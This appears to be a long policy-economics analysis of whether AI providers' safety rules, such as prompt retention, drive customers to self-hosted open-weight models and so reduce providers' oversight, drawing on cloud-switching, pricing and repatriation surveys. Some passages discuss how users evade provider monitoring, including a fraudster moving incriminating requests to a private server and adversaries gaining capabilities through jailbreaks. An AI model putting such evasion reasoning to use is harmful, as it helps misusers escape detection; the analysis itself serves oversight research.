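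Providers may rarely catch the most capable attackers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that determined adversaries already get the abilities of the strongest closed models through jailbreaks and by copying a model's behaviour from its answers. If so, d is small for this group, and providers lose few detections when its members leave. But the paper's evidence on jailbreaks consists of examples showing that safeguards can fail, and these don't show how often providers catch the people who try. A count of detections is also a poor guide when groups differ greatly in the harm they do, since detecting one spy may matter more than detecting a hundred spammers.

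### Partial moves, other hosts and lasting departures

For businesses that divide their work among several suppliers (multi-homing), L should be the share of relevant activity that moves, but detection may not fall in proportion to L. Suppose a provider has a 5 percent chance of noticing each incriminating request. If a fraudster makes 20 of them, the provider has a 64 percent chance of noticing at least one. If the fraudster moves ten of the requests to a private server, the chance falls to 40 percent, so moving half the activity reduces the chance of detection by less than half. A more careful fraudster would move all 20 and keep using the closed model for harmless work. The provider would then have no chance of noticing an incriminating request, even if most of the account's traffic had stayed.

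The assumption about leavers who don't self-host is probably too generous. Another closed provider may detect problems at the old rate, but a third-party host that keeps no prompts by default probably won't. Let t be the share of leavers who go to such hosts, and k the hosts' detection rate as a fraction of the old one. The break-even condition becomes

L[h + t(1 − k)] / (1 − L) > g

In the mildest case in the table, 5 percent of users left and a fifth of those self-hosted. If another half of those who left chose hosts that detect problems at a fifth of the old rate, the gain needed would rise from about 1 percent to about 3 percent. The hosts would account for twice as much of the loss as self-hosting. A host that checked live traffic well could remove most of its share of the loss without storing anything.

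Detection is also a poor measure of harm, which is what most people care about. A restriction that reduces oversight can still reduce harm if the closed model is far enough ahead of the best open-weight model. Suppose each harmful user could do 100 units of harm with a closed model without safeguards, and the provider's refusals and bans already prevent 30 of them. If the best open-weight model allows only 60 units, a user who switches to it does 10 units less harm than before, despite being unmonitored. If it allows 90 units, each user who switches does 20 units more. In the case where 60 percent of users leave and 80 percent of those self-host, 480 out of 1,000 harmful users would then add 9,600 units of harm. To offset that, the provider would have to prevent another 24 units for each of the 400 users who stay.

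A company that has bought its own hardware is less likely to return to a provider it left. Pan and colleagues put the cost of graphics processors for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at $30,000. At their 2025 prices, the same amount of text from GPT-5 would cost nearly $1,000 a month. A company weighs that monthly bill against the $30,000 when deciding whether to buy, but once it owns the processors, running them costs only about $20 a month for electricity, plus whatever it pays people to look after the machines. It could sell the processors, or replace them when they become outdated, but withdrawing the rule may not be enough to bring it back.

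A rule can therefore reduce oversight long after the provider drops it. Suppose a provider drops a rule after three months, but the customers who bought hardware stay away for three years. The loss then lasts twelve times as long as the gain. In the mildest case, the improvement needed during those three months rises from about 1 percent to almost 13 percent, even if every other customer who left returns as soon as the rule ends.

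The result also depends on how many providers adopt the rule. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI laboratories that race for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. When one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety benefit of a common rule. But a common rule among closed providers still leaves customers free to self-host. If one provider's rule drives away 200 of its 1,000 customers, of whom 180 choose a competitor and 20 self-host, the break-even gain is 2.5 percent. If every closed provider then adopts the rule, perhaps 120 of the 180 stay and 60 self-host. Fewer customers leave, but 80 now self-host instead of 20, so the break-even gain rises to 8.7 percent, although every provider also detects more.

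### The displacement argument

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, published in April 2026 by Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes the best-developed case that restrictions reduce visibility. Gomes expects that if governments restrict access to AI without offering a supervised alternative, people will use it more through informal channels, depend more on foreign cloud companies, and turn to providers outside Western regulation. Activity that someone can now partly audit would move to places where almost nobody can audit it.

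Gomes thinks the outcome depends on what accompanies the restriction. Subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more people on systems that can be audited, although those who want to avoid oversight would still go elsewhere. Such services lower h in the break-even formula. He would prefer to let model weights circulate and to build verification into the chips that run them.

He mostly has in mind limits on weights and chips. A provider's retention rule differs from these because it leaves open-weight models freely available, so users can switch to them. The mechanism could be the same in both situations, but evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the other, and his evidence isn't directly about either.

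He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, until the US Department of Justice broke it up. The case shows that some buyers will break the law to get hardware that a government has denied them, but not that they had been anyone's monitored customers. He also points out that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free programs let people run compressed versions on home computers. That makes self-hosting easier, so it lowers S. But the model count includes many small variants of the same few originals, and even a count of downloads wouldn't show how many downloaders had left a provider, or why.

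His third piece of evidence points in the opposite direction. The research firm Gartner surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders in 2025, and 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. Employers had imposed those restrictions. When an employee pastes company documents into a public chatbot, the employer loses oversight of that activity and the chatbot's provider gains it.

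None of these figures gives a value for L, h or g. Commey notes a related gap: Gomes does not compare how restrictions affect the security of different groups. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, and says only that displacement may offset the benefit where no other form of governance exists.

*Model Panic*, from the think tank R Street Institute, argues more strongly that whenever the United States makes its own models less accessible or less reliable, users are "merely redirected to other options". It gives the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 as an example. This is advocacy, and the availability of a substitute is weak evidence of how many people switched to it. Those who did could also be using it through a host, in which case L has risen but h may not have.

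### Formal models of AI safety rules

Economists have modelled how companies respond to AI safety rules, but they have mostly left out customers who respond by self-hosting. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) comes closest. In its model, one provider sells access to several competing firms. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training, each firm negotiates a fee and adds its own training, and the firms then compete for customers. Safety here means fewer accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. The model excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly.

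Minimum safety standards raise total investment in this setting, but if a standard is too strict, firms may refuse to use the model or the provider may leave the market. In an appendix, Tsoy gives the firms an open-weight alternative. This strengthens their bargaining position and lowers the provider's fees, but doesn't change investment as long as the firms stay with the provider. A firm that uses the open-weight model must pay for all further safety training itself, and total investment is generally lower because no provider is training one model for everyone.

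Tsoy analyses regulation and open weights separately, but his assumptions suggest how they would interact. If a standard applies to firms whatever model they use, a firm can't avoid it by switching to open weights, because it would then have to do the provider's share of the safety work as well as its own. If the standard applies only to the provider's model, as a provider's own terms of use always do, and it raises the model's price, switching becomes more attractive.

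A rule can also backfire when nobody leaves. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general developer that makes a system and a specialist that improves it, each of whom pays for some of its safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each contributes half a unit of safety without regulation, for a total of 1. If a regulator then requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.9, the developer can contribute nothing, because the specialist must make up the difference. As long as the specialist still makes a profit, the product comes to market slightly less safe than before. Suitable standards for both companies avoid this problem and can leave both better off. Tsoy finds no such effect, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler assumptions about costs, competition and bargaining. Companies in that earlier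 model can take part or abstain, in which case both earn nothing, so they have no open-weight model to fall back on.

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats open weights as the developer's choice. A regulator penalises models below a set level of openness and exempts the rest, much as the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork. If the penalty is small compared with the income from a closed model, the developer pays it and keeps its model closed, which leaves both the developer and the companies that build on its model worse off. If the penalty and the required openness are both very high, the developer withdraws the model. Between these extremes, the rule produces more open models. That would lower V for customers of every closed provider, but the paper does not model this effect or safety risks.

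Commey's model includes both monitoring and different kinds of users, but it concerns whether a laboratory should release a model's weights. Withholding them delays only those who cannot find a substitute. In his illustrative baseline, sophisticated adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to find one, and defenders take about 1.43 years. After one year, roughly 61 percent of the adversaries and 50 percent of the defenders would have an adequate substitute. Restriction then gives adversaries a head start over defenders, but it can still be the better policy if it keeps out enough opportunists. Each of the four release policies he compares is best under some assumptions, and how often each is best depends heavily on the range of values he allows.

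One of those policies gives defenders the model early. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models this idea with a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for flaws. Early access lets the bank make repairs before the attack begins, and the longer it lasts, the stronger the case for holding the bank liable for a breach. This depends on the attacker not having access in the meantime. Commey specifies that defenders must finish deploying their protection before the model's public release and before adversaries obtain a substitute. If a comparable open-weight model is already available to download, defenders have no head start.

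## What it costs to switch: evidence from cloud services and AI models

Regulators have studied switching costs much more closely in cloud computing than in AI. Cloud companies rent out computers, storage and software over the internet, and very few of their customers ever change supplier.

### How often cloud customers switch

In its *Cloud services market study final report* of October 2023, Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, described technical differences that force customers to rework their data and applications for another cloud, and discounts that encourage them to stay with one provider. It also criticised high fees for transferring data out, and referred the market to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) for a fuller investigation.

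The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that less than 1 percent of customers switch provider each year. Customers more often add a second provider than replace the first, but few small and medium-sized customers do either, and large customers generally keep most of their spending with one provider. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. The CMA calculated that if prices were 5 percent above the competitive level, customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year.

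Transfer fees, also called egress fees, are most burdensome for small customers and those that store a lot of data relative to their total bill. Technical obstacles affect almost all customers. Each cloud company builds its own versions of databases and other services, so an application written for one may need rewriting for another. An application spread over two clouds is also delayed when its parts exchange data, and staff who know one system may not know the other. Many customers conclude that moving is not worth the expense and effort.

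It is hard to say how much of this reluctance the fees cause. The CMA's *Appendix O Customer views on egress fees* notes that the fees may have affected some customers who don't name them as decisive. A company that expects to spend a year rewriting its software may rule out switching before it works out what the transfer would cost.

The two regulators differ somewhat on committed-spend discounts, which customers earn by promising to spend a minimum amount over a set period. Ofcom worried that the structure of these discounts pushes customers towards a single provider. The CMA agreed that they can influence where customers place their work, but found that rivals could profitably compete against them and that the discounts do not harm competition in their current form. The discounts can still delay a move. A company that has spent $600,000 of the $1 million it promised for this year would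 save little by taking its work elsewhere before the year ends.

### Transfer fees after the EU Data Act

Since January 2024, the European Union's Data Act has barred cloud providers from charging departing customers more than the provider's own costs, and from January 2027 they may charge nothing. The CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes* reports that IBM told the CMA it would follow this timetable for customers in the EU, but that its at-cost rate does not apply in Britain.

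British customers are getting similar terms through commitments from cloud providers. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft agreed to drop transfer fees for UK customers who switch, and to give them at least 180 days to complete the move. Both also agreed to lower the fees for customers who use two clouds at once.

There is no good evidence yet that customers have responded. In March 2026 the CMA wrote that the effect of the British changes on customer choice "remains to be seen". Its figure of less than 1 percent comes from an investigation that ended in July 2025, 18 months after the EU's at-cost rule began, but the figure is not a comparison of switching before and after the rule. Even when the transfer is free, the customer must still rewrite its software and retrain its staff. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the rewriting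 work to some degree, which would make it easier to leave a cloud company and, by the same logic, an AI provider.

### What an AI customer has to move

A company that uses a hosted model accumulates material tailored to that model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists conversation histories, prompt libraries, internal tests, connections to other software, and the credentials and access rules that go with them. A customer-service program, for example, may depend on a prompt that gets one model to answer in a fixed format. Another model may add a polite opening sentence, which causes the program that reads the answer to fail. The company finds out only by running its tests again, and some of those tests may reflect how the old model behaved.

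Agents take more work to move than chatbots because a coding agent needs permission to read and change a company's code and to run inside its automated build system. The table separates the work of switching between hosted models from the work of self-hosting.

| What must move | To another hosted model | To a self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Rewrite those that depend on the old model's habits | The same |
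| Tests | Run them again and revise some | The same, plus tests of speed under load |
| Agent tools | Reconnect them to code, databases and other software | The same, and replace any tools the provider supplied |
| Permissions | Issue new credentials and access rules | The same, and secure the servers |
| Contracts | Review new data terms and guarantees | Buy or rent hardware, with no model provider to hold liable |
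| Daily operation | The provider's job | The company's job, including updates and outages |

Routers such as OpenRouter, which offers hundreds of models through one interface, remove much of the programming work listed in the middle column. Usage on OpenRouter shifts quickly between models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ten leading models in December 2025 had held 20 percent of the market four months earlier, and none of them had existed ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in the year.

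Some of this movement was between models from the same company. A new model in Anthropic's Sonnet series took demand mainly from older Sonnet models. Customers who upgraded had to repeat their tests but kept their provider, so turnover among models overstates turnover among providers. Some customers do change providers completely, though. Taboga relays a report that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

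Self-hosting requires decisions that a hosted service makes for its customers. For *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, Kulp (2026) interviewed Harman Kaur, technology chief of the software company Tanium, who was evaluating an open-weight model. Tanium found the model as good as closed models on some tasks, but still had to decide how to govern its use and whether customers would accept a Chinese model if one performed better. Another company, SmartBear, was testing open-weight models to cut costs and delays, and to avoid depending on an AI lab that might launch a competing product. Neither company said it was considering open-weight models because of refusals or data-retention rules.

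A larger survey also suggests that operations are the main difficulty. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports on 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications in May 2026. Of these, 79 percent used open models and 71 percent used closed ones, but only 51 percent of those using open models ran them in live products, compared with 63 percent for closed models. At large enterprises the figure for closed models rose to 73 percent, while for open models it stayed between 53 and 57 percent at companies of every size. SlashData infers that a lack of money or expertise is not what keeps open models out of live products, since large companies have more of both. That is plausible, but large companies may also have stricter security reviews, which would hide the benefit of their bigger budgets.

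Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) lists the obstacles developers named in the same survey. High computing costs were the most common at 27 percent, followed by security and compliance at 26 percent, maintenance at 24 percent and difficult deployment at 23 percent. Only 17 percent said the models were not good enough. Many of these developers may have used open-weight models through third-party hosts, which handle most of the maintenance, so the burden on those who self-host is probably heavier than these figures suggest.

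### The volume at which self-hosting pays

A worked example shows how much a company must use a model before running its own server becomes cheaper. Suppose its software sends four input tokens for every output token it receives. At the mid-2026 prices Taboga lists, a million tokens in that mix cost $18 on Claude Fable 5, $9 on the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and $2 on a paid service running the open-weight model GLM-5.2.

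To run a model like GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, the company buys a server with eight graphics processors. The costs here are assumptions, since hardware prices and salaries vary widely. The server costs $396,000, or $11,000 a month over three years. That price is well above the $240,000 at the top of the range that Pan and colleagues used in 2025, because the strongest open-weight models have grown. Electricity, space and repairs add $4,000 a month, and one and a half engineers at $240,000 a year each, including benefits, add $30,000. The total is $45,000 a month, regardless of how much the company uses the model.

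| Service replaced | Price per million tokens | Monthly use at which self-hosting costs the same |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $18 | 2.5 billion tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $9 | 5 billion tokens |
| GLM-5.2 on a paid service | $2 | 22.5 billion tokens |

About 230 programmers, each using a million tokens every working day, would use five billion tokens a month. The company would need about 1,000 such programmers to reach 22.5 billion. If they all worked the same office hours, the server would have to process nearly 35,000 tokens a second, so the company might well need a second server, which would raise the threshold again.

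Salaries make up two-thirds of the cost. A company that already employs enough people to run such machines would pay $15,000 a month, and each threshold would fall by two-thirds. But hosted services charge much less for input that a customer sends repeatedly, as Demirer and colleagues explain. A company whose prompts all begin with the same long instructions therefore pays less than the list price and needs a higher volume to justify a server.

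Suppose a company spends $18,000 a month on 2 billion Opus 4.8 tokens, and its provider introduces a retention rule. Self-hosting would cost $27,000 a month more, so avoiding the rule would have to be worth more than that to the company, even before counting any loss of quality. Using GLM-5.2 through a paid service would cost $4,000 a month, saving the company $14,000. If it chose a host that stores no prompts, it could get most of the privacy it wants without buying a server. The company has a strong reason to self-host only if no outside company may receive its text, as might be true of a hospital.

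These sums do not apply to one person with a suitable computer, who pays no engineers and can run a small model for the price of the electricity, but who gives up capability. Mozilla reports that the best model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and that the best model that fits on one graphics processor scores 23 points below. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, scored 57 on this index at its release in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even if compressed to four bits each.

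### Why customers paid more for closed models

Hosted closed models kept most of their customers in 2025 despite much cheaper competition. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) matched daily prices and usage on OpenRouter from May to September 2025 with test scores. Closed models processed about 80 percent of the tokens and took about 96 percent of the revenue. Weighted by use, they cost roughly six times as much as open-weight models. (The study's average summer prices, $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open-weight ones, imply a factor of eight.) Open-weight models still averaged 89.6 percent of the closed models' score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

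In some cases, customers chose a model that was more expensive and did worse on tests. The open-weight Qwen 235B scored 0.75 on GPQA, compared with 0.67 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and also beat it on a programming test, at about a tenth of the price. GPT-4.1 was still used far more. Nagle and Yue simulated moving all users of closed models to better and cheaper open-weight models where these existed, and average prices fell by about 70 percent. Across the whole market, that would have saved customers about $24.8 billion in 2025, but this estimate extrapolates from OpenRouter, which handles only around 1 percent of the market and whose customers may not be typical.

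The premium could reflect switching costs, but Nagle and Yue also list qualities that tests miss, security concerns, the wish for a supplier who can be held liable, and ignorance of the alternatives. Their data cannot separate these explanations, though other evidence helps a little.

OpenRouter's common interface makes changing models about as easy as it can be, so programming work cannot explain much of the premium there. Earlier commitments to a model can't explain most of it either, because so much of the use was new. Taboga estimates that weekly traffic on OpenRouter grew about fourteenfold between January 2025 and January 2026. The developer of a new application has no old prompts to rewrite and could have started with an open-weight model. However, some of the growth will have come from existing applications, whose developers would have had to redo work to switch.

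Quality probably matters more than "90 percent of the performance" suggests. If a closed model answers 80 percent of questions correctly, an open-weight model with 90 percent of its performance answers 72 percent correctly. It makes 28 errors per 100 questions instead of 20, which is 40 percent more, and in a long task one error can spoil everything that follows. Programming made up nearly half of recent OpenRouter use in Demirer and colleagues' data, and programmers chose models close to the best available. People who wanted translation or role-play mostly used weaker models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) similarly found that on GPQA, open-weight models offered the best results at low and medium cost, while closed models had the lowest error rates.

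Customers' response to price also suggests that they do not regard the models as interchangeable. *State of AI* (2026) found that, across different models on OpenRouter, a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. Demirer and colleagues estimated that when several hosts offered the same model, a 10 percent price cut raised a host's use by slightly more than 10 percent. This contrast is consistent with customers caring much more about which model they get than about who runs it. But OpenRouter by default sends more traffic to cheaper hosts of the same model, so some of the response to hosts' prices came from its software and not from customers.

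One piece of evidence does favour switching costs, or at least inertia. Nagle and Yue observe that customers could have made some of the savings by moving to newer closed models that were better and cheaper. Distrust of open-weight models can't explain why someone stays with an outdated closed one. Those customers either hadn't noticed the newer models or didn't think the saving was worth another round of tests.

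Trust is harder to measure, but it decides the choice for some customers. Banks, hospitals and public bodies need documented data handling and a supplier they can hold to a contract, as Taboga points out, and a downloaded model provides neither. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, likewise thinks customers pay the large laboratories partly for service guarantees and binding confidentiality promises. Some distrust is mistaken. Nagle and Yue met organisations that feared foreign agents could intercept their queries to a foreign-trained model even when it ran on their own machines.

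Quality and trust probably explain more of the premium for closed models on OpenRouter than the labour of switching does. This matters for safety policy because a provider can damage trust much faster than switching can become easier. If customers pay extra partly for confidentiality, a provider that withdraws a promise to delete their data takes away part of what they were paying for. Whatever explains the premium, closed models did not hold their share of traffic for long. By July 2026, those from the four leading American laboratories carried only 23 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, though their absolute use was still rising.

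### The capability gap in late 2026

The value a customer loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on how far those models trail closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag on 3 December by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A customer who refuses to use Chinese models therefore faces about twice the lag.

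Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide to how a model will handle a company's own work. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives the widest range, 6 to 18 months.

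The gap varies by task as well. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On the narrower task of writing rules that detect attacks, *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) found no gap. When models could take as many steps as they needed, the open-weight GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.74 at $2 a run, and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 at $50. Under the benchmark's usual limit of 70 messages, the leading open-weight and closed models were indistinguishable.

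For many customers, a lag of a few months matters very little. A company that was satisfied with Claude Fable 5.1 in September could get similar test scores from Kimi K3.1 Pro in December. The lag matters most to customers who always need the strongest model, and they are also the most affected by rules that apply only to the strongest models. But customers who can manage with a slightly weaker model don't have to leave Anthropic, because its retention rule exempts its older models. Kimi K3 performed about as well at its release as Claude Opus 4.8. Using an older Claude model would spare customers a new contract, new credentials and a security review.

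A server is a commitment of several years, so the customer must also guess whether the gap will stay small. Alderson warns that developers of open-weight models have been tightening their licences or keeping their newest models private. Kimi K2.6's licence, for instance, requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users to display the model's name in their products. Alderson also lists Meta among the companies that had stopped releasing weights, but Meta has since published a new open-weight model, in August 2026. A company that self-hosts keeps the model it has downloaded whatever the developer does next, but it has no guarantee of an open-weight successor.

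### Where the cloud comparison holds and where it fails

Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one AI model in a month rose from about 25 to 50 percent between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of these firms still gave over 90 percent of their use to a single model. Large cloud customers also concentrate their spending. In both markets, customers often use a second supplier for experiments or as a backup, so a company that opens an account with a third-party host has not necessarily moved much work there.

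The comparison is also reasonable for self-hosting, which requires hardware and skilled staff. A company that stores its data in Amazon's cloud would face transfer fees and delays if it ran a model on its own premises and sent the data back and forth. It could avoid both by renting graphics processors from Amazon and running the model there. Surveys of cloud repatriation, in which companies move work from the cloud back to their own machines, show more directly how many make this harder move.

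The cloud figure of less than 1 percent a year is probably far too low for switches between hosted models. Cloud companies store their customers' databases, whereas a model receives the text it needs with each request. Five billion tokens of English come to roughly 20 gigabytes, which would cost $2 to transfer at ten cents a gigabyte. Customers that have fine-tuned a closed model lose that work when they switch, but most have little to move. Because new models appear every few months, customers have to repeat their tests regularly even if they stay, and testing a rival at the same time adds little work.

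Amazon and Microsoft sell open-weight models alongside closed ones, so a customer can often replace Claude or GPT with an open-weight model under the same cloud contract. The CMA found in 2025 that AI played only a limited part in customers' choice of cloud, but expected that part to grow.

The cloud figure also covers ordinary years, when customers could always stay where they were. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, its users had to move their work to another model, at least temporarily, and bear much of the switching cost.

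## Surveys of cloud repatriation and of companies hosting their own AI

Cloud repatriation is the closest precedent for switching from hosted AI models to self-hosted ones, because in both cases the company takes over equipment and maintenance that a supplier used to provide. Most large companies say they are repatriating or plan to, but very few have left the public cloud.

### From planned moves to completed exits

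The most quoted figure comes from the bank Barclays' surveys of chief information officers. Kinney's *Survey says* (2024) reports that 43 percent of them were planning to bring work back from the public cloud in the second half of 2020, and 83 percent in the first half of 2024. The software company Azati gives 86 percent for the end of 2024. These figures count companies that plan to move work, so a company that means to move one small application counts as much as one that means to move everything, as Channelnomics' *Breaking Down the 83% Public Cloud Repatriation Number* points out. Spending on the largest clouds kept rising over the same period.

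Barclays does not sell servers, but executives who spread its figure run companies that sell hardware or software for private clouds. Hock Tan, the head of Broadcom, showed the figure on a slide to customers at a conference where he was promoting his company's private-cloud software. Michael Dell, whose company makes servers, posted a photograph of the slide.

In surveys, most companies plan to move some of their work out of the cloud, but few plan to move all of it. Node4, an IT services company, surveyed 601 executives at mid-sized firms about their plans for the coming year. According to ITPro's *Enterprises are keen on cloud repatriation*, 97 percent planned to move something: 49 percent only a few applications, 43 percent a "significant" number, and 5 percent everything. Channelnomics says the research firm IDC has for years put the share of companies repatriating some work above 70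 percent, but IDC's *Storm Clouds Ahead* (2024) reports that only 8 to 9 percent plan to repatriate completely. The rest choose particular items to move, such as live data and backups.

Uptime Institute's *Trends in Public Cloud Adoption* (2026) covers moves that companies have already made. In late 2025 the institute, which certifies data centres, asked 189 data-centre owners and operators whether they had moved any live applications out of a public cloud in the past twelve months, and 40 percent had. Of the 57 who then described the effect, no more than 12 percent, or seven companies, had stopped using public cloud altogether. If those 57 are typical of the movers, at most 5 percent of all the companies asked had stopped using public cloud. Over the same year, 57 percent of a slightly larger group had moved applications into a public cloud. The companies surveyed all ran data centres already,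 so they could bring work back more easily than most.

A year earlier, Uptime Institute's *Cloud repatriation is overstated* (2025) reported that a quarter of the companies that had moved something out of the cloud had left it or greatly reduced their use of it.

OpenText (2025), which sells private-cloud services, reports many more exits than other surveys, with 67 percent of decision-makers saying they had moved work back and 14 percent saying they had left the public cloud entirely. It counted only "qualified" respondents, and if the screening favoured people already interested in repatriation, both figures would be too high for companies in general. Even so, about four in five of the companies that had moved work back were still using a public cloud.

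| Survey | Who answered | What it counts | Some work | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays, early 2024 | Chief information officers | Plans | 83% | No figure |
| Node4 | 601 executives at mid-sized firms | Plans for the next year | 97% | 5% |
| IDC, 2024 | Companies that buy servers and storage | Plans | No figure | 8–9% |
| Uptime Institute, late 2025 | 189 data-centre owners and operators | Moves in the past year | 40% | At most 5% |
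| OpenText, 2025 | "Qualified" decision-makers | Moves at any time | 67% | 14% |

Flexera, which sells software for managing cloud costs, runs the annual State of the Cloud survey. Its summary of the latest edition, Flexera (2026), covers 753 decision-makers and gives no repatriation rate. It reports that 73 percent combine public and private clouds and that 58 percent use generative AI services in a public cloud, up from 50 percent a year before. CIO Dive reported that companies in the 2025 edition were moving selected work out of the cloud while their cloud budgets grew.

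Completed moves do not seem to have grown as plans have. In mid-2021, 48 percent of more than 600 data-centre customers and staff told 451 Research that they had moved some work away from the largest public clouds in the past year. Uptime's figure for 2025 is 40 percent. The samples differ, so this is weak evidence of a decline, but Barclays' measure of plans nearly doubled between 2020 and 2024. The length of the period matters too. When Cloudian (2026), a maker of storage systems, asked 212 IT decision-makers about the past 24 months instead of 12, 75 percent reported a move.

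Leaving the cloud entirely can save some companies a lot of money. ITPro's *"Missed expectations" are driving the cloud repatriation trend* reports that 37signals, which makes the project-management software Basecamp, expects to save $10 million over five years by replacing the cloud with its own hardware. That is $2 million a year, enough to pay eight engineers at the $240,000 assumed in the earlier self-hosting example. Such savings depend on steady demand, because a company that owns its hardware must have enough for its busiest period. If its traffic triples every December, most of its machines will sit idle in quieter months.

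### Where companies run their AI models

None of this shows which AI models a company uses. A company that leaves the public cloud entirely can still send prompts to Claude from its own servers, and that use remains fully visible to Anthropic. A company can also self-host a model on Amazon's cloud.

A survey by the bank Morgan Stanley comes closest to measuring self-hosting directly. According to CNFOL's *海外研选* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, the bank questioned 103 people in September 2026 who make decisions about AI at American companies with revenue of at least $500 million. All the companies already had AI in live use. Open-weight models were in use at 83 percent of them but processed only 33 percent of their tokens. Of that open-weight work, 46 percent ran in a public cloud and 27 percent on infrastructure the companies controlled.

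Multiplying 33 percent by 27 percent suggests that about 9 percent of these companies' tokens went through open-weight models on their own infrastructure. This estimate is rough because it combines averages from different questions, and it leaves out companies that self-host on rented cloud machines. If all the open-weight work in public clouds were self-hosted this way, the share would be about 24 percent. The true share is probably well below that, because many of these companies use services such as Microsoft Foundry and Amazon Bedrock, where the cloud company can run the model for them.

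The gap between 83 percent and 9 percent has the same cause as the gap in the cloud surveys. A company counts as a user of open-weight models if it uses one for anything. The most common families in the Morgan Stanley survey were Google's Gemma, used by 44 percent of open-weight users, and Microsoft's Phi, used by 38 percent. Both consist mostly of small models, which suit narrow, repetitive jobs and are poor substitutes for the strongest closed ones. Xu's *开源 vs 闭源* cites a McKinsey survey of 700 technology leaders in 41 countries, in which 63 percent had adopted open models, usually alongside closed ones. Some respondents may not know whether the models they use are open-weight. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 27 percent of organisations could not say with confidence which of theirs were.

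Companies that sell the equipment report much larger movements. Cisco's *The AI Infrastructure Report* (2026) found that 60 percent of organisations had moved AI work from the cloud to their own premises. Cloudera, which sells data software for private and public clouds, put the figure at 66 percent in a survey of 1,500 technical staff reported by Virtualization Review (2026). Cloudian's figure of 93 percent includes companies that were only evaluating a move, according to Weekly Voice's *Enterprise Survey Finds 93% Are Repatriating AI Workloads or Evaluating a Move*. Yet Cisco's respondents expected a slight shift towards the public cloud, and 29 percent of Cloudera's expected to spend more on it.

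These three surveys also measure the wrong thing for a study of oversight. "AI work" can include training a model or forecasting sales, which need not involve a provider's language model. And if a company was already running an open-weight model on rented Amazon machines, moving it to the company's own server doesn't reduce any model provider's oversight, because none was receiving the prompts.

### The UBS figure and the view from practitioners

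On 23 June 2026, Karl Keirstead's team at the bank UBS published a note on companies' AI spending. According to Caixin's *瑞银：60%的企业正通过设立“护栏”机制控制AI支出* (2026), the note found that 60 percent of companies were introducing some kind of guardrail to monitor or limit their use of tokens. The note separately described technology companies sending simpler tasks to cheaper Chinese open-weight models, but gave no percentage for them. The headline of Zhao's *瑞银发现：60%已开始控制AI支出，企业转向低成本模型与开源中国模型* puts the two findings side by side, so a hasty reader could conclude that 60 percent of companies had switched.

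Zhao's article describes a large global bank that began running Alibaba's open-weight Qwen on its own premises to control its spending on tokens. The bank now pays for hardware capacity instead of for each token, and it avoids the compliance risk of sending its data to an outside host of a Chinese model. It still uses Claude and other expensive models for part of its work, so Anthropic has kept the customer but can see less of what the bank does than before.

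By August, such cases were still unusual among large companies outside the technology industry. Keirstead's next survey found that these companies mostly relied on GPT and Claude and that few prioritized Chinese open-weight models, Zhao reports in *瑞银企业调研：AI支出依旧强劲，“自建”软件已成趋势，数据管理层至关重要*. Technology companies were more willing to use those models.

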